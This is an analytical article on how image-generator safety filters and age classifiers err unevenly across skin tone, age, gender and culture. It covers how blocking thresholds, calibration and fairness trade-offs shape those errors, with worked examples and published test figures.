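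Filters can also make both kinds of error more often for the same group. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the text filters of image generators with prompts in several English dialects. One filter gave harmless prompts in African American Vernacular English higher toxicity scores, and another was worse at detecting harmful prompts in the same dialect. Dialect had little effect on the image generator itself. Because these filters check only text, the result is not evidence about skin tone, but it is a reason not to infer a group's rate of one error from its rate of the other.

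### Tests that come close

Doh and colleagues ran the five-class network on 26,400 generated pictures and also compared its flags for Asian, Black and White people. But they didn't measure errors, and they grouped people by the race named in the prompt, not by skin tone, which can vary widely within a race.

*Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2025), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reports a test with harmless prompts that asked for people of varied age, gender and skin colour. Filters blocked 8% of them, about the same as the 8.4% blocked in a test with ordinary photo captions. The test could have measured false blocks by skin tone, but AWS doesn't break down the 8% by skin colour or separate the prompt filter from the output filter. *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025), AWS's document for a newer generator, instead reports that the system blocked 97.3% of the biased content observed in testing. That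 figure covers stereotypes and hate, and doesn't measure whether the filter treats harmless pictures of different people equally.

Many test sets contain too few darker-skinned people to reveal whether filters miss nude images of them at a different rate. The blog post *nudity detection in ai why diverse data sets matter* (2018) counted only 15 pictures of non-white women in one set of 90 nude pictures. A filter that missed three of those 15 and none of the others would miss 20% of the pictures of non-white women but still have an overall recall of 97%.

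### How to measure skin tone

A better test also needs a reliable way to label skin tone. Besides the Fitzpatrick scale, researchers use the Monk scale, which has ten shades and represents darker skin in more detail. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) used it to test whether vision-language models judged personal traits, such as politeness, differently depending on the skin tone of the person in a picture. The same method could test safety judgments, but comparing ten groups takes many more pictures than comparing two.

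Measuring skin tone automatically brings back the problems of the old colour rules. A common measure is the Individual Typology Angle (ITA), for which a higher angle means lighter skin:

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b)

The individual typology angle estimates skin tone from L, the skin's lightness on a scale from 0 to 100, and b, how yellow it is. Skin with an L of 40 and a b of 20 has an angle of −27°. If brighter light raises L to 55, the angle becomes 14°, although the person hasn't changed. *TrustSkin* (2025) reports that the angle often misclassifies medium and dark skin for this reason, and gets better results by also using hue.

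Automatic tools for measuring skin tone can fail to locate the skin correctly. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) describes a method that included some of the background and left out parts of faces, particularly dark-skinned faces. *INFELM* (2025) notes that the varied artistic styles of generated images make skin even harder to detect. Human annotators are therefore a safer choice, preferably several for each image.

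One advantage of generated pictures is that researchers could make pairs of unsafe pictures of invented adults that differ only in skin tone. Annotators would check that pose, clothing and lighting matched and that both pictures broke the same written policy. If the true miss rates were 5% and 18%, as in the simple model, about 100 unsafe pictures per group would usually be enough to detect the difference, though a smaller gap would take many more.

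If such a test did find a gap, using a single threshold for all skin tones might be part of the cause. *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* (2025) found this in a model that marks patches of psoriasis in photographs. Choosing a separate threshold for each skin type improved the results for type VI by up to 31%, without retraining. An output filter could do the same only if it first estimated each person's skin tone, and errors in that estimate would cause blocking errors.

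## How do age and culture change the errors?

Leu and colleagues found that classifiers can give different results for harmless photographs of children, young adults and older people. Some generators also apply stricter rules when they estimate that a person is under 18, so a wrong guess about age can lead to a wrong block. Culture matters mostly because people disagree about which pictures are unsafe.

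### False blocks by age group

Of the two photograph collections in the audit, only GCC came with perceived ages. Leu and colleagues used pictures in which everyone appeared to belong to the same age group. The counts here follow from the published rates and group sizes:

| Harmless pictures flagged | Aged 0–14 (745) | Aged 15–29 (2,535) | Aged 30–64 (2,980) | Aged 65 or over (223) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
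| Five-class network | 8 (1.1%) | 23 (0.9%) | 11 (0.4%) | 0 |
| LAION's NSFW detector | 9 (1.2%) | 312 (12.3%) | 105 (3.5%) | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 68 (9.1%) | 172 (6.8%) | 119 (4.0%) | 13 (5.8%) |

Two of the three classifiers flagged children more often than any other age group, but the paper's text and table differ on which classifier was the exception. In the text, it is Stable Diffusion's checker, which flagged young adults most often. In the table, it is LAION's detector, which flagged children less often than either young adults or people aged 30 to 64.

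The checker flagged 9.1% of the pictures of children, more than twice its rate for people aged 30 to 64. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. They run from about 7% to 11% for children and 3% to 5% for the older group. The five-class network flagged only eight pictures of children, too few to show whether its rate for them differs from its rate for young adults.

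Many of the wrongly flagged children were babies wearing nothing or only a nappy, so exposed skin probably contributed. Leu and colleagues could not explain the rest. The checker is slightly stricter when a picture matches one of its three hidden "special care" concepts, which might also contribute if any of them describes children. An operator could reasonably decide to block every picture of an undressed child, and some of these flags would then be correct.

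LAION's detector flagged women far more often than men, so flag rates could differ between age groups partly because the groups contain different shares of women. For gender to explain the whole gap between the two middle groups, women would have to appear in about 65% of the pictures of people aged 15 to 29 but only 16% of the pictures of people aged 30 to 64. That seems unlikely, but a smaller difference could explain part of the gap.

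The detector seems to react much less to pictures of girls than to pictures of women. It flagged 9 of the 745 pictures of children. If half of those pictures showed girls, and the detector flagged girls as often as it flagged women overall, it would have flagged about 71. One possible reason is that the sexual pictures in its training data mostly showed adults.

The audit can't show how filters treat people close to 18, the age at which many companies' rules change, because its second age group puts 15-year-olds together with 29-year-olds.

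### Classifiers that look for people under 18

The first public version of Sora, in December 2024, used a classifier to check whether a prompt or an uploaded picture involved someone under 18. If an uploaded picture seemed to show a real child, OpenAI refused to turn it into a video. If a text prompt seemed to call for someone under 18, the system processed it but applied much stricter thresholds for sexual, violent and self-harm content, including when it checked the finished video.

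OpenAI tested the classifier on 4,974 pictures. Its policy was to reject realistic children but allow fictitious ones, such as cartoon characters, as long as the content wasn't sexual. Only the first row of this table should therefore contain flags:

| Test pictures | Number | Flagged as a child | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 2.1% missed |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 2.6% wrongly flagged |
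| Fictitious adults | 965 | 7 | 0.7% wrongly flagged |
| Fictitious children | 1,050 | 323 | 30.8% wrongly flagged |

These error rates are calculated from the counts because two of the accuracies printed in the card appear to be swapped. The card gives 99.28% for realistic adults and 97.37% for fictitious adults, but the counts give 97.37% and 99.27%. The printed figure implies that the classifier mistook 0.7% of realistic adults for children, when the true figure was 2.6%.

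The 30.8% for fictitious children mostly reflects a different kind of mistake, in which the classifier was right that the pictures showed children but wrong about whether they looked real. These pictures account for 323 of the 366 wrong flags and are the main reason OpenAI reported a precision of only 81%. Among pictures of realistic people, 98% of the flags were correct.

That 98% depends on a test set with more children than adults. Suppose users upload 10,000 realistic pictures of people, and 200 show children. At the same error rates, the classifier would catch about 196 of the pictures of children and wrongly flag about 258 pictures of adults, so only 43% of its flags would be correct.

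OpenAI adapted its Sora classifier into a new one for the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) says the new classifier labeled each uploaded picture as showing no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult or a photorealistic child. At launch, users could not edit photographs of children, but they could generate realistic pictures of children from scratch, subject to the usual rules. OpenAI tuned the classifier to label borderline cases "child" and warned that it might label young-looking adults as children.

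| Photorealistic people in the test | Number | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |
| Adults | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Children | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

OpenAI didn't publish how many adults the classifier mistook for children, but the table implies that it was between 19% and 22%, allowing for rounding. A recall of 0.776 means it gave about 206 of the 919 adults a wrong label, either "child" or "no photorealistic person". The top row shows that it failed to recognise a person in only about 1% of the pictures of people, or roughly 20. It must therefore have labelled at least 186 or so of the adults "child".

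Sora's classifier mistook 2.6% of adults in realistic images for children and caught about the same share of children as the older classifier. This doesn't prove that the newer classifier was worse, because the two test sets may differ in difficulty. For example, the newer test may have included more adults in their late teens and twenties, who are easier to mistake for children. Adults whom Sora's classifier mistook for children could not edit photographs of themselves.

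Both sets of figures describe classifiers that checked what users submitted, not what the models generated. Sora also had an output classifier for minors, but OpenAI published no error rates for it. Nor did it publish error rates for the tighter thresholds Sora 2 applied when an upload seemed to show a minor. The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 mentions several extra sets of evaluations for the riskier categories involving minors, but gives no results by age.

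A mistake about age still affects the output filter when it changes the threshold the filter uses. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless pictures at its ordinary threshold and 10% at the stricter one for minors. If the system mistakes 2.6% of adults for minors, the FPR for pictures of adults rises only to 2.2%. If it mistakes 20%, the FPR rises to 3.6%. Mistaking a minor for an adult removes the extra protection and makes misses more likely.

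### How well can software judge age?

In the 2024 Sora system card, OpenAI acknowledged that age classifiers can have racial biases and might systematically underestimate the ages of people from some racial groups. It published no breakdown by race of its own classifier's errors. The best measurements come from tests of related software, which websites use to estimate visitors' ages from photographs of their faces and keep children away from adult content.

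The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested six programs that estimate age from a person's face, using about 11.5 million photographs from government records. In 2024, NIST reported that their mean absolute error, the average number of years by which an estimate was too high or too low, was 3.1 on visa photographs, down from 4.3 a decade earlier. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's, and NIST didn't know why. Accuracy also varied with region of birth, and a program that did well on one group could do badly on another.

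An error of three years sounds small, but it matters a lot near a legal limit. If the mistakes follow a bell curve centred on the true age, the curve's standard deviation is:

σ = mean absolute error × √(π/2)

For an error of 3.1 years, σ is about 3.9 years. This table shows how often such a program would place people of different ages below two possible cut-offs:

| True age | Estimated to be under 18 | Estimated to be under 25 |
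|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70% | 99% |
| 20 | 30% | 90% |
| 25 | 4% | 50% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 10% |

With a cut-off of 18, the program would classify three in ten 16-year-olds as adults. Treating everyone who looks under 25 as a possible minor, known as Challenge 25, nearly removes that error but also flags nine in ten 20-year-olds. An image generator that used Challenge 25 would apply its rules for minors to a large share of pictures of young adults.

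The same model shows what a bias against one group would do. If the program underestimated the ages of people from one region by two years, it would place 10% of their 25-year-olds under 18 instead of 4%, so more adults would be wrongly blocked. It would also mistake fewer of their 16-year-olds for adults, 15% instead of 30%, so teenagers would be better protected.

Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that differences between groups were shrinking among programs submitted by May 2026. The company Innovatrics had brought its mean error for East African women and men below 3.5 years. Entrust's program had false negative rates of 6.0% for females and 12.8% for males, though these were among the lowest NIST had recorded.

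NIST (2026) defines these false negatives as people who are old enough but whom the program judges too young. For an output filter that looks for minors, the same mistake would be a false positive. Entrust's program made this mistake about twice as often for males, although the 2024 tests had found larger errors for women. Both results can be true because the 2024 tests measured the size of the error in years, while the Entrust result measures how often the error crosses a cut-off.

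Programs may also systematically misjudge teenagers' ages. When a photograph leaves someone's age unclear, an estimate closer to the average reduces the model's error, so young people's ages can be overestimated and old people's underestimated. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) found this pattern. On one set of photographs, estimates averaged 3.3 years too high for the youngest people and 4.8 years too low for the oldest, though the average over everyone was almost exactly right. A filter with this bias would more often treat minors as adults.

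That study found the largest errors among people over 45, whereas *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a review of the field, reports that accuracy tends to be worst for teenagers and young adults. Errors near 18 matter most for a filter, because mistaking a 60-year-old for a 55-year-old doesn't change whether it treats the person as an adult.

Another advantage of photographs is that the people in them have real ages. An invented person has only an apparent age, and perhaps one stated in the prompt. The 2026 study's model matched people's guesses (an average error of 4.2 years) slightly better than true ages (4.8 years), which suggests that it learned to estimate apparent age. That may be the right measure for generated pictures, but the policy has to specify it. If a prompt specifies a 25-year-old and the picture appears to show a 16-year-old, a rule based on the prompt and one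 based on appearance lead to different decisions.

### A rule based on bare skin

In October 2026, The Guardian tested how four chatbots handled requests to alter a woman's clothing in AI-generated portraits. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026), ChatGPT and Grok removed a woman's hijab on request but refused to remove a woman's dress. Google's Gemini at first refused to remove the hijab, but when the journalists asked it to make the woman look more "western", it produced a picture of her without it. Claude replied that it couldn't edit images.

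The chatbots' explanations suggest a rule based on bare skin. ChatGPT wrote that removing a dress "would expose the person's body", whereas removing a hijab changes a head covering. Grok called the hijab edit a relatively simple change of clothing or hair, and offered to replace the dress with underwear. Chatbots can give plausible explanations that don't match how their safety systems work, so these replies are weaker evidence than the edits themselves.

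The test covered editing requests to whole chatbots, so it gives no error rate for an output filter. It does show how a filter could follow its policy perfectly and still pass an image that many people consider a violation. A filter enforcing a rule against nudity would be correct to pass a portrait of a woman with uncovered hair, but passing it would be a miss if the rule prohibited removing religious dress without consent. ChatGPT generated text acknowledging that exposing the hair of someone who wears a headscarf could violate her privacy or religious practice.

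A member of the French parliament prompted the test by sharing a photograph of a real Muslim woman, altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. Tech Times UK reports that it is unclear who edited the photograph or with what software.

The output filter would need to compare the edited portrait with the original, because nothing in the edited portrait shows that the woman was wearing a hijab before. Making the filter more sensitive to skin would not solve this problem. One of the checks in ChatGPT Images 2.5 analyses uploaded pictures together with the prompt to look for malicious edits, so it has the necessary information. Whether it should block such an edit depends on the policy.

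Generators can also remove a hijab by mistake. *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a letter to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn from a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a test of 25 paid image and headshot tools. When she uploaded photographs of women wearing hijabs, 22 tools removed the hijab entirely and drew hair in its place. The other three gave inconsistent results, and sometimes kept a distorted or partial head covering.

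The generator made the first error here, but none of the 22 tools stopped the altered picture from reaching the user. The website Practice Source, which identifies the researcher as Moazzam, reports that hardly anyone has studied the removal of religious dress as a form of discrimination. The essay *(Un)dressed* describes a related paradox in which people use AI to undress women who dress modestly and to cover women who wear revealing clothes, in both cases replacing the woman's choice of clothing with their own.

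Companies write some religious subjects into their policies. In its tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI put religious figures and religious satire in a category called "Other". Of the hostile prompts in that category, 1.64% led the larger model, Sunburst, to produce an unsafe image. But the category also includes fabricated pictures of real people and attempts to trick the system, so we can't conclude much about religion from that figure. The card doesn't mention religious dress.

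### One filter under several definitions of nudity

Leu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universal list of body parts whose exposure makes a picture NSFW, and that the answer varies with culture and context. An invented example shows how far the error rates can move. A filter checks 1,000 pictures of adult women and blocks the 50 that show bare breasts. In 20 of those, the woman is wearing traditional dress that leaves the breasts uncovered. Among the 950 pictures that it passes, 200 show women in swimwear. Here are its error rates under three policies:

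| Policy | Unsafe pictures | Misses | False blocks | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bare female breasts | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| No bare female breasts, except in traditional dress | 30 | 0 | 20 | 0% | 2.1% |
| No bare female breasts or swimwear | 250 | 200 | 0 | 80% | 0% |

The filter makes the same 1,000 decisions under each policy. Under the second, its FPR is only 2.1%, but it wrongly blocks all 20 pictures of the traditional dress. If those pictures all show women from one community, its members can't make ordinary pictures of their own clothing. Making the filter less sensitive to bare breasts might let these pictures through, but also some of the 30 that the policy forbids. To apply the exception, the filter has to recognise the dress or the occasion, much as a filter that allows breast cancer awareness pictures has to recognise their purpose.

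The PLACES study did not determine how many of the sexual pictures that ShieldGemma 2 passed were misses and how many Google's policy allowed. Finding out would require people from each place to label the same pictures twice, once under Google's written policy and once by their own standards. A filter's disagreement with the first set of labels would measure its errors, and the difference between the two sets would show how far the policy departs from local standards.

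## Where should the blocking threshold be set?

The best threshold depends on what share of the images reaching the filter are unsafe, and on how much worse it is to let an unsafe image through than to block a safe one, which is a value judgement. It may also depend on who is in the picture, because the same threshold can produce very different error rates for different groups of people.

### The curve of recall against FPR

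The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a filter's recall against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. It runs from blocking nothing, where both rates are zero, to blocking everything, where both are 100%. A better classifier has a higher curve, with more recall at each false positive rate. Changing the threshold only moves the filter to a different point on its curve.

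Take the bell-curve model used earlier for skin tone, with harmless images scoring around 0 and unsafe ones around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. These scores aren't probabilities, so they can be above 1. If 10,000 images reach the filter and 100 are unsafe, five possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | FPR | Recall | False blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 50.0% | 13 | 50 |
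| 2.5 | 0.6% | 69.1% | 61 | 31 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 84.1% | 225 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 661 | 7 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 97.7% | 1,571 | 2 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2.5 catches 19 more unsafe images and wrongly blocks 48 more safe ones. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1 catches about four more unsafe images and wrongly blocks 910 more safe ones.

Developers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing. This filter's area is 0.98, but at an FPR of 0.1% it would miss more than half of the unsafe images. The area can be high despite this because it averages over every FPR, including many that no operator would accept.

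Results from real classifiers can also change quickly at low FPRs. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested language models as detectors of unsafe text and false statements. On one test, one model's recall rose from 38% at an FPR of 1% to 64% at 3%. *GuardPaint* (2026), which presents a safety method for image generators, reports that a small shift in the threshold of the object detector Grounding DINO produced either many false blocks or many misses.

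### Weighing a miss against a false block

If an operator can say how bad each mistake is, the best threshold follows from a short calculation. Let C_block be the cost of a false block, C_miss the cost of a miss, and q the probability that a particular image is unsafe. Blocking the image does harm only if it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − q) × C_block. Letting it through does harm only if it is unsafe, so the expected cost is q × C_miss. Blocking is the better choice when

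(1 − q) × C_block < q × C_miss

which rearranges to

q > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false block, the filter should block any image whose chance of being harmful is above 1/51, or about 2%. It should therefore block an image that has a 97% chance of being harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example from banking, where it can make sense to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. A threshold of 50% is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

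In the batch of 10,000 images, if each false block counts as 1 and each miss as 50, the total is 1,019 at a threshold of 2 and 995 at 1.5. The lowest total is about 924, at a threshold of 1.73, the score at which an image has a 2% chance of being unsafe.

Choosing the ratio of 50 is difficult. Researchers have tried to estimate a similar ratio for decisions about criminal defendants, but even there the estimates vary widely. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites figures that make wrongly judging someone low-risk from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as wrongly judging them high-risk. Those ratios would put the threshold anywhere from 28% down to about 6%.

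An operator can also easily count the harm of a false block twice, by scoring each harmless picture as +1 if delivered and -1 if blocked. The difference between the two outcomes is then 2 instead of 1, which nearly doubles the threshold, to 3.8%. Elkan found this kind of mistake in a widely used set of loan data, and recommends measuring every outcome from the same baseline.

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes giving each case its own threshold when errors are worse in some cases than in others. A filter could use a threshold of 17% for mild gore in an invented scene, where a miss might be only five times as bad as a false block, and 0.2% for nudity involving a real person, where a miss might be 500 times as bad.

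### Why the rule needs calibrated scores

The rule requires probabilities, but a filter produces only scores. If the scores are calibrated, so that about 2% of the images scored at 0.02 are unsafe, the operator can use them as probabilities. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that when the operator has only a calibrated score, no other way of using it gives a lower expected loss.

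A calibrated score still needs adjusting when the base rate changes, and Elkan gives the general formula. Here is what the adjustment does to the example filter when a miss is 50 times as bad as a false block. The third column gives the threshold for a version of the score calibrated on a test set in which half of the images were unsafe:

| Base rate in the app | Best threshold, original score | Best threshold, calibrated on a half-unsafe test | FPR | FNR |
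|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.15 | 17.7% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 1.73 | 0.66 | 4.2% | 10.2% |
| 0.1% | 2.50 | 0.95 | 0.6% | 30.8% |

In every row, the filter blocks images with more than a 2% chance of being unsafe in that app. But if an operator whose base rate of unsafe images is 1% set the half-unsafe version's threshold to 0.02, the filter would block 42% of harmless images.

The table also shows that an operator who improves the prompt checks has a reason to loosen the output filter. When fewer unsafe images reach the filter, a low threshold causes just as many false blocks but prevents fewer misses.

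Most evidence on calibration comes from filters for text. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts a model's verdicts into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of verdicts in the group) × |share right − average confidence|

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 95% confident in 80 of 100 verdicts and right about 85% of those, and is 60% confident in the other 20 and right about 60% of them, its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.10, or 8%. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine text filters built on language models. None had an average calibration error below 11%, and many were overconfident. On prompts written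 to defeat safeguards, one filter had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. The researchers left out commercial moderation services because their scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

A filter can separate safe from unsafe content well and still give unreliable probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that two of the strongest text classifiers in its comparison gave less reliable confidence estimates than LLaDA-Guard did.

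Poor calibration can often be fixed. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a constant, chosen on labelled examples, before turning them into probabilities. This changes the model's confidence but not the order of its scores, so the ROC curve stays the same. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), temperature scaling cut the calibration error of ResponseGuard, a model that checks chatbots' answers to text and images, from 4.3% to 1.5%.

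A filter's average error can be small even when its error at the threshold is large. A filter that blocks at 2% needs accurate probabilities near 2%, and checking them there takes many labelled images. If the probabilities are accurate, about 20 of every 1,000 images scored near 2% should be unsafe. Even if labellers found exactly 20 in a sample of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 1.2% to 3.1%.

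An operator can skip calibration by trying many thresholds on labelled images and keeping the one whose errors do the least total harm. Elkan recommends something similar for classifiers that rank cases well but give extreme probabilities. The labelled images must have the app's base rate, or the operator must weight them to match it.

### Setting a maximum FPR

Many operators would struggle to quantify the harm of a miss but could say what share of harmless images they are willing to block. They can set that share as the maximum FPR and choose the lowest threshold that stays within it to minimize misses. With a maximum of 1%, the example filter's threshold would be 2.33 and it would miss 25% of unsafe images. Lowering the maximum to 0.1% would raise the miss rate to 54%.

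This method doesn't need calibrated scores or a known base rate, and the operator can set the threshold using only harmless images, which are easy to collect. The choice still implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false block. At a base rate of 1%, a threshold of 2.33 is the best choice only if a miss is about eight times as bad. An operator who believes a miss is 50 times as bad should allow more false blocks. For the worst material, such as sexual images of children, it may make more sense to fix a minimum recall and accept the resulting false blocks.

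The method requires scores with enough variety. Na tested a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. This left few useful places to set a threshold. At a maximum FPR of 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

The false positive rate (FPR) in use can also differ from the one the operator chose. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) tested this on a watermark detector, which faces the same problem as a safety filter. The researchers split the data at random 20 times, each time setting the threshold on one part to target an FPR of 5% and checking it on the rest. The actual FPR ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%.

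Setting a threshold to meet a low limit on the false positive rate (FPR) takes a lot of data. If an operator tests 10,000 harmless images and sets the threshold to block the ten with the highest scores, the measured FPR is 0.1%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.17%. That range doesn't account for changes in what users ask for.

### One threshold and two groups

Suppose group A's harmless and unsafe images score around 0 and 3, as before, but group B's score around 0.5 and 3.5 because the classifier adds half a point to every picture of someone in that group. The classifier still separates harmless from unsafe images equally well in both groups.

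| Threshold | FPR, group A | FPR, group B | FNR, group A | FNR, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 6.7% | 2.3% |

As in the skin-tone model, the higher-scoring group has more false blocks and fewer misses. A stricter filter widens the gap in false blocks from 4.4 to 9.2 percentage points, although the ratio between the two groups' false-block rates falls from 2.9 to 2.4. The gap in misses shrinks from 9.2 to 4.4 points.

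The stricter threshold has a worse trade-off for group B than for group A. For every 1,000 harmless pictures of each group, it wrongly blocks 92 more of group B and 44 more of group A than the looser threshold does. For every 100 unsafe pictures of each group, it catches about four more of group B and nine more of group A.

An operator who lowers the threshold in response to a scandal could worsen this kind of inequality without noticing, because the overall figures would show only fewer misses and more false blocks. The photograph audits described earlier mostly measured false blocks at one threshold per classifier, so they can't show how the gaps would change at another.

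The same score also corresponds to a different chance of being unsafe in each group. If 1% of each group's images are unsafe, an image of group A with a score of 2 has a 4.3% chance of being unsafe, but an image of group B with that score has only a 1% chance. If the filter should block images with more than a 2% chance of being unsafe, it should block the image of group A and allow the image of group B.

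### Why three measures can't all be equal

When groups have different base rates, a filter generally cannot have the same FPR, FNR and precision for all of them, however well it is engineered.

The reason is arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate and PPV the filter's precision for that group (short for "positive predictive value"). As a share of all the group's images, correct blocks make up p × (1 − FNR) and false blocks make up (1 − p) × FPR. For every correct block there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, so:

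(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the equation that Chouldechova used:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same FNR, the last two factors are equal. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so if the base rates differ, the FPRs must differ unless the filter makes no false blocks or catches nothing.

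Suppose 1% of a generator's pictures of men and 4% of its pictures of women are unsafe, perhaps because it sexualises women without being asked. A filter with a precision of 50% and an FNR of 10% for both must have an FPR of 0.9% for men and 3.75% for women. If it instead has an FPR of 1% and the same FNR for both, its precision is 48% for men and 79% for women.

Chouldechova derived the result to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk far more often than white ones. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Both statements could be true because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data had reoffended. With those rates, a tool with equal precision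 for both groups could not also have had equal error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that doesn't depend on a threshold. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, the average score of harmless cases is the same in both groups, and so is the average score of unsafe cases. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

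Both results limit what a filter can achieve, but neither justifies every gap between groups. Groups A and B in the example could have identical base rates, in which case the extra half point would cause the entire gap. Before a company attributes its filter's unequal errors to different base rates, it should measure those rates.

The cost rule conflicts with equal error rates in the same way. The generator described earlier produces unsafe pictures 1% of the time for men and 4% for women. If the example filter separates safe from unsafe equally well for both, and blocks every picture with more than a 2% chance of being unsafe, taking each group's base rate into account, its FPR is 4.2% for men and 10.5% for women. That threshold minimises total cost, but a woman who asks for a harmless picture of herself is refused more often than a man who does the same, because the generator's other pictures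 of women are more often unsafe.

For an output filter, equal FPRs and FNRs across groups seem more important than equal precision. Someone who asks for a harmless picture wants the same chance of getting it as anyone else, and someone whose likeness is misused wants the same protection. Precision matters more if blocks have further consequences, such as when an operator suspends accounts after several blocked pictures. Low precision for one group then means more of the suspensions linked to that group's pictures are undeserved.

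### Should each group have its own threshold?

If a filter adds half a point to every picture of group B, the obvious remedy is to give group B a threshold half a point higher. The last row of this table supposes that the system sorts 10% of the pictures into the wrong group:

| | FPR, group A | FPR, group B | FNR, group A | FNR, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 6.7% |
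| 1.75 for A, 2.25 for B | 4.0% | 4.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| The same, with 10% in the wrong group | 3.7% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 9.9% |

Separate thresholds reduce the overall error rates as well as redistributing errors between groups. If the groups are the same size, the average FPR falls from 4.5% to 4.0% and the average FNR from 11.3% to 10.6%, because the filter no longer treats the extra half point as evidence of harm. Kleinberg and colleagues note that when scores aren't calibrated within each group, a decision-maker has a clear incentive to treat people with the same score differently. The psoriasis study described earlier gained accuracy on the darkest skin in this way.

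One legal objection is that the system would be making decisions based on race or sex, even if it did so to correct a bias. Some laws forbid that directly. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991, for example, bars employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes in employment tests. The Act doesn't cover image filters, and it is unclear how discrimination law would apply to them, especially when the person in the picture is invented. Privacy law could also matter when users upload photographs of real people, since European data protection law specially protects data that reveals racial or ethnic origin.

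One reply is that a single threshold isn't neutral if the scores are biased. Another is that generators already apply stricter thresholds to pictures of minors. That comparison is limited, though, because the rules are meant to be different for children but mostly the same for women and men, and for lighter and darker skin.

The first practical objection is that the system would have to recognise the group, and its estimates of gender or skin tone would be worst for people who fit the categories least well. Many pictures also show several people from different groups. The last row of the table suggests that occasional mistakes needn't ruin the benefit, since with 10% of pictures in the wrong group, the gap in FPR is 0.9 points instead of 4.4. This assumes that the mistakes are random. If the system always put the same people in the wrong group, such as gender-nonconforming men, they would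 gain nothing or be worse off.

More seriously, the group with fewer false blocks also loses protection. In the table, misses for group B rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. If group B is women, the correction lets through more sexual images of the people most often targeted with such images. An operator could limit this by using separate thresholds only for pictures of invented people and keeping a strict threshold for pictures of real people.

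Separate thresholds also can't help when a classifier recognises one group's unsafe images less well. Suppose group C's harmless images score around 0, like group A's, but its unsafe images score around 2 instead of 3. At a threshold of 2, the FPR is 2.3% for both groups, but the filter misses 16% of group A's unsafe images and 50% of group C's. Lowering group C's threshold to 1 would cut its misses to 16% but raise its FPR to 16%. Only a better classifier would reduce both. OpenAI's child-abuse detector may have this problem with images tagged as Black, but its recall by racial group isn't enough to tell without each group's FPR.

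Retraining the classifier on more balanced data to remove the bias from its scores is usually better than correcting for the bias afterwards with separate thresholds for each group. Retraining requires information about people's groups only during training and testing. Separate thresholds are more useful as a test. If a higher threshold for one group makes both of its error rates match everyone else's, the classifier merely scores that group's pictures too high. If no threshold does, the classifier is worse at judging that group's pictures.

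### Stricter thresholds for some uses

Companies more often vary the threshold by how a picture was made or where it will appear. The first public version of Sora had stricter thresholds for uploaded images than for text prompts, according to OpenAI. This makes sense because an uploaded photograph may show a real person, so a miss can do much more harm. But stricter thresholds also wrongly block more people who start from a photograph, including those who just want to animate a picture of themselves.

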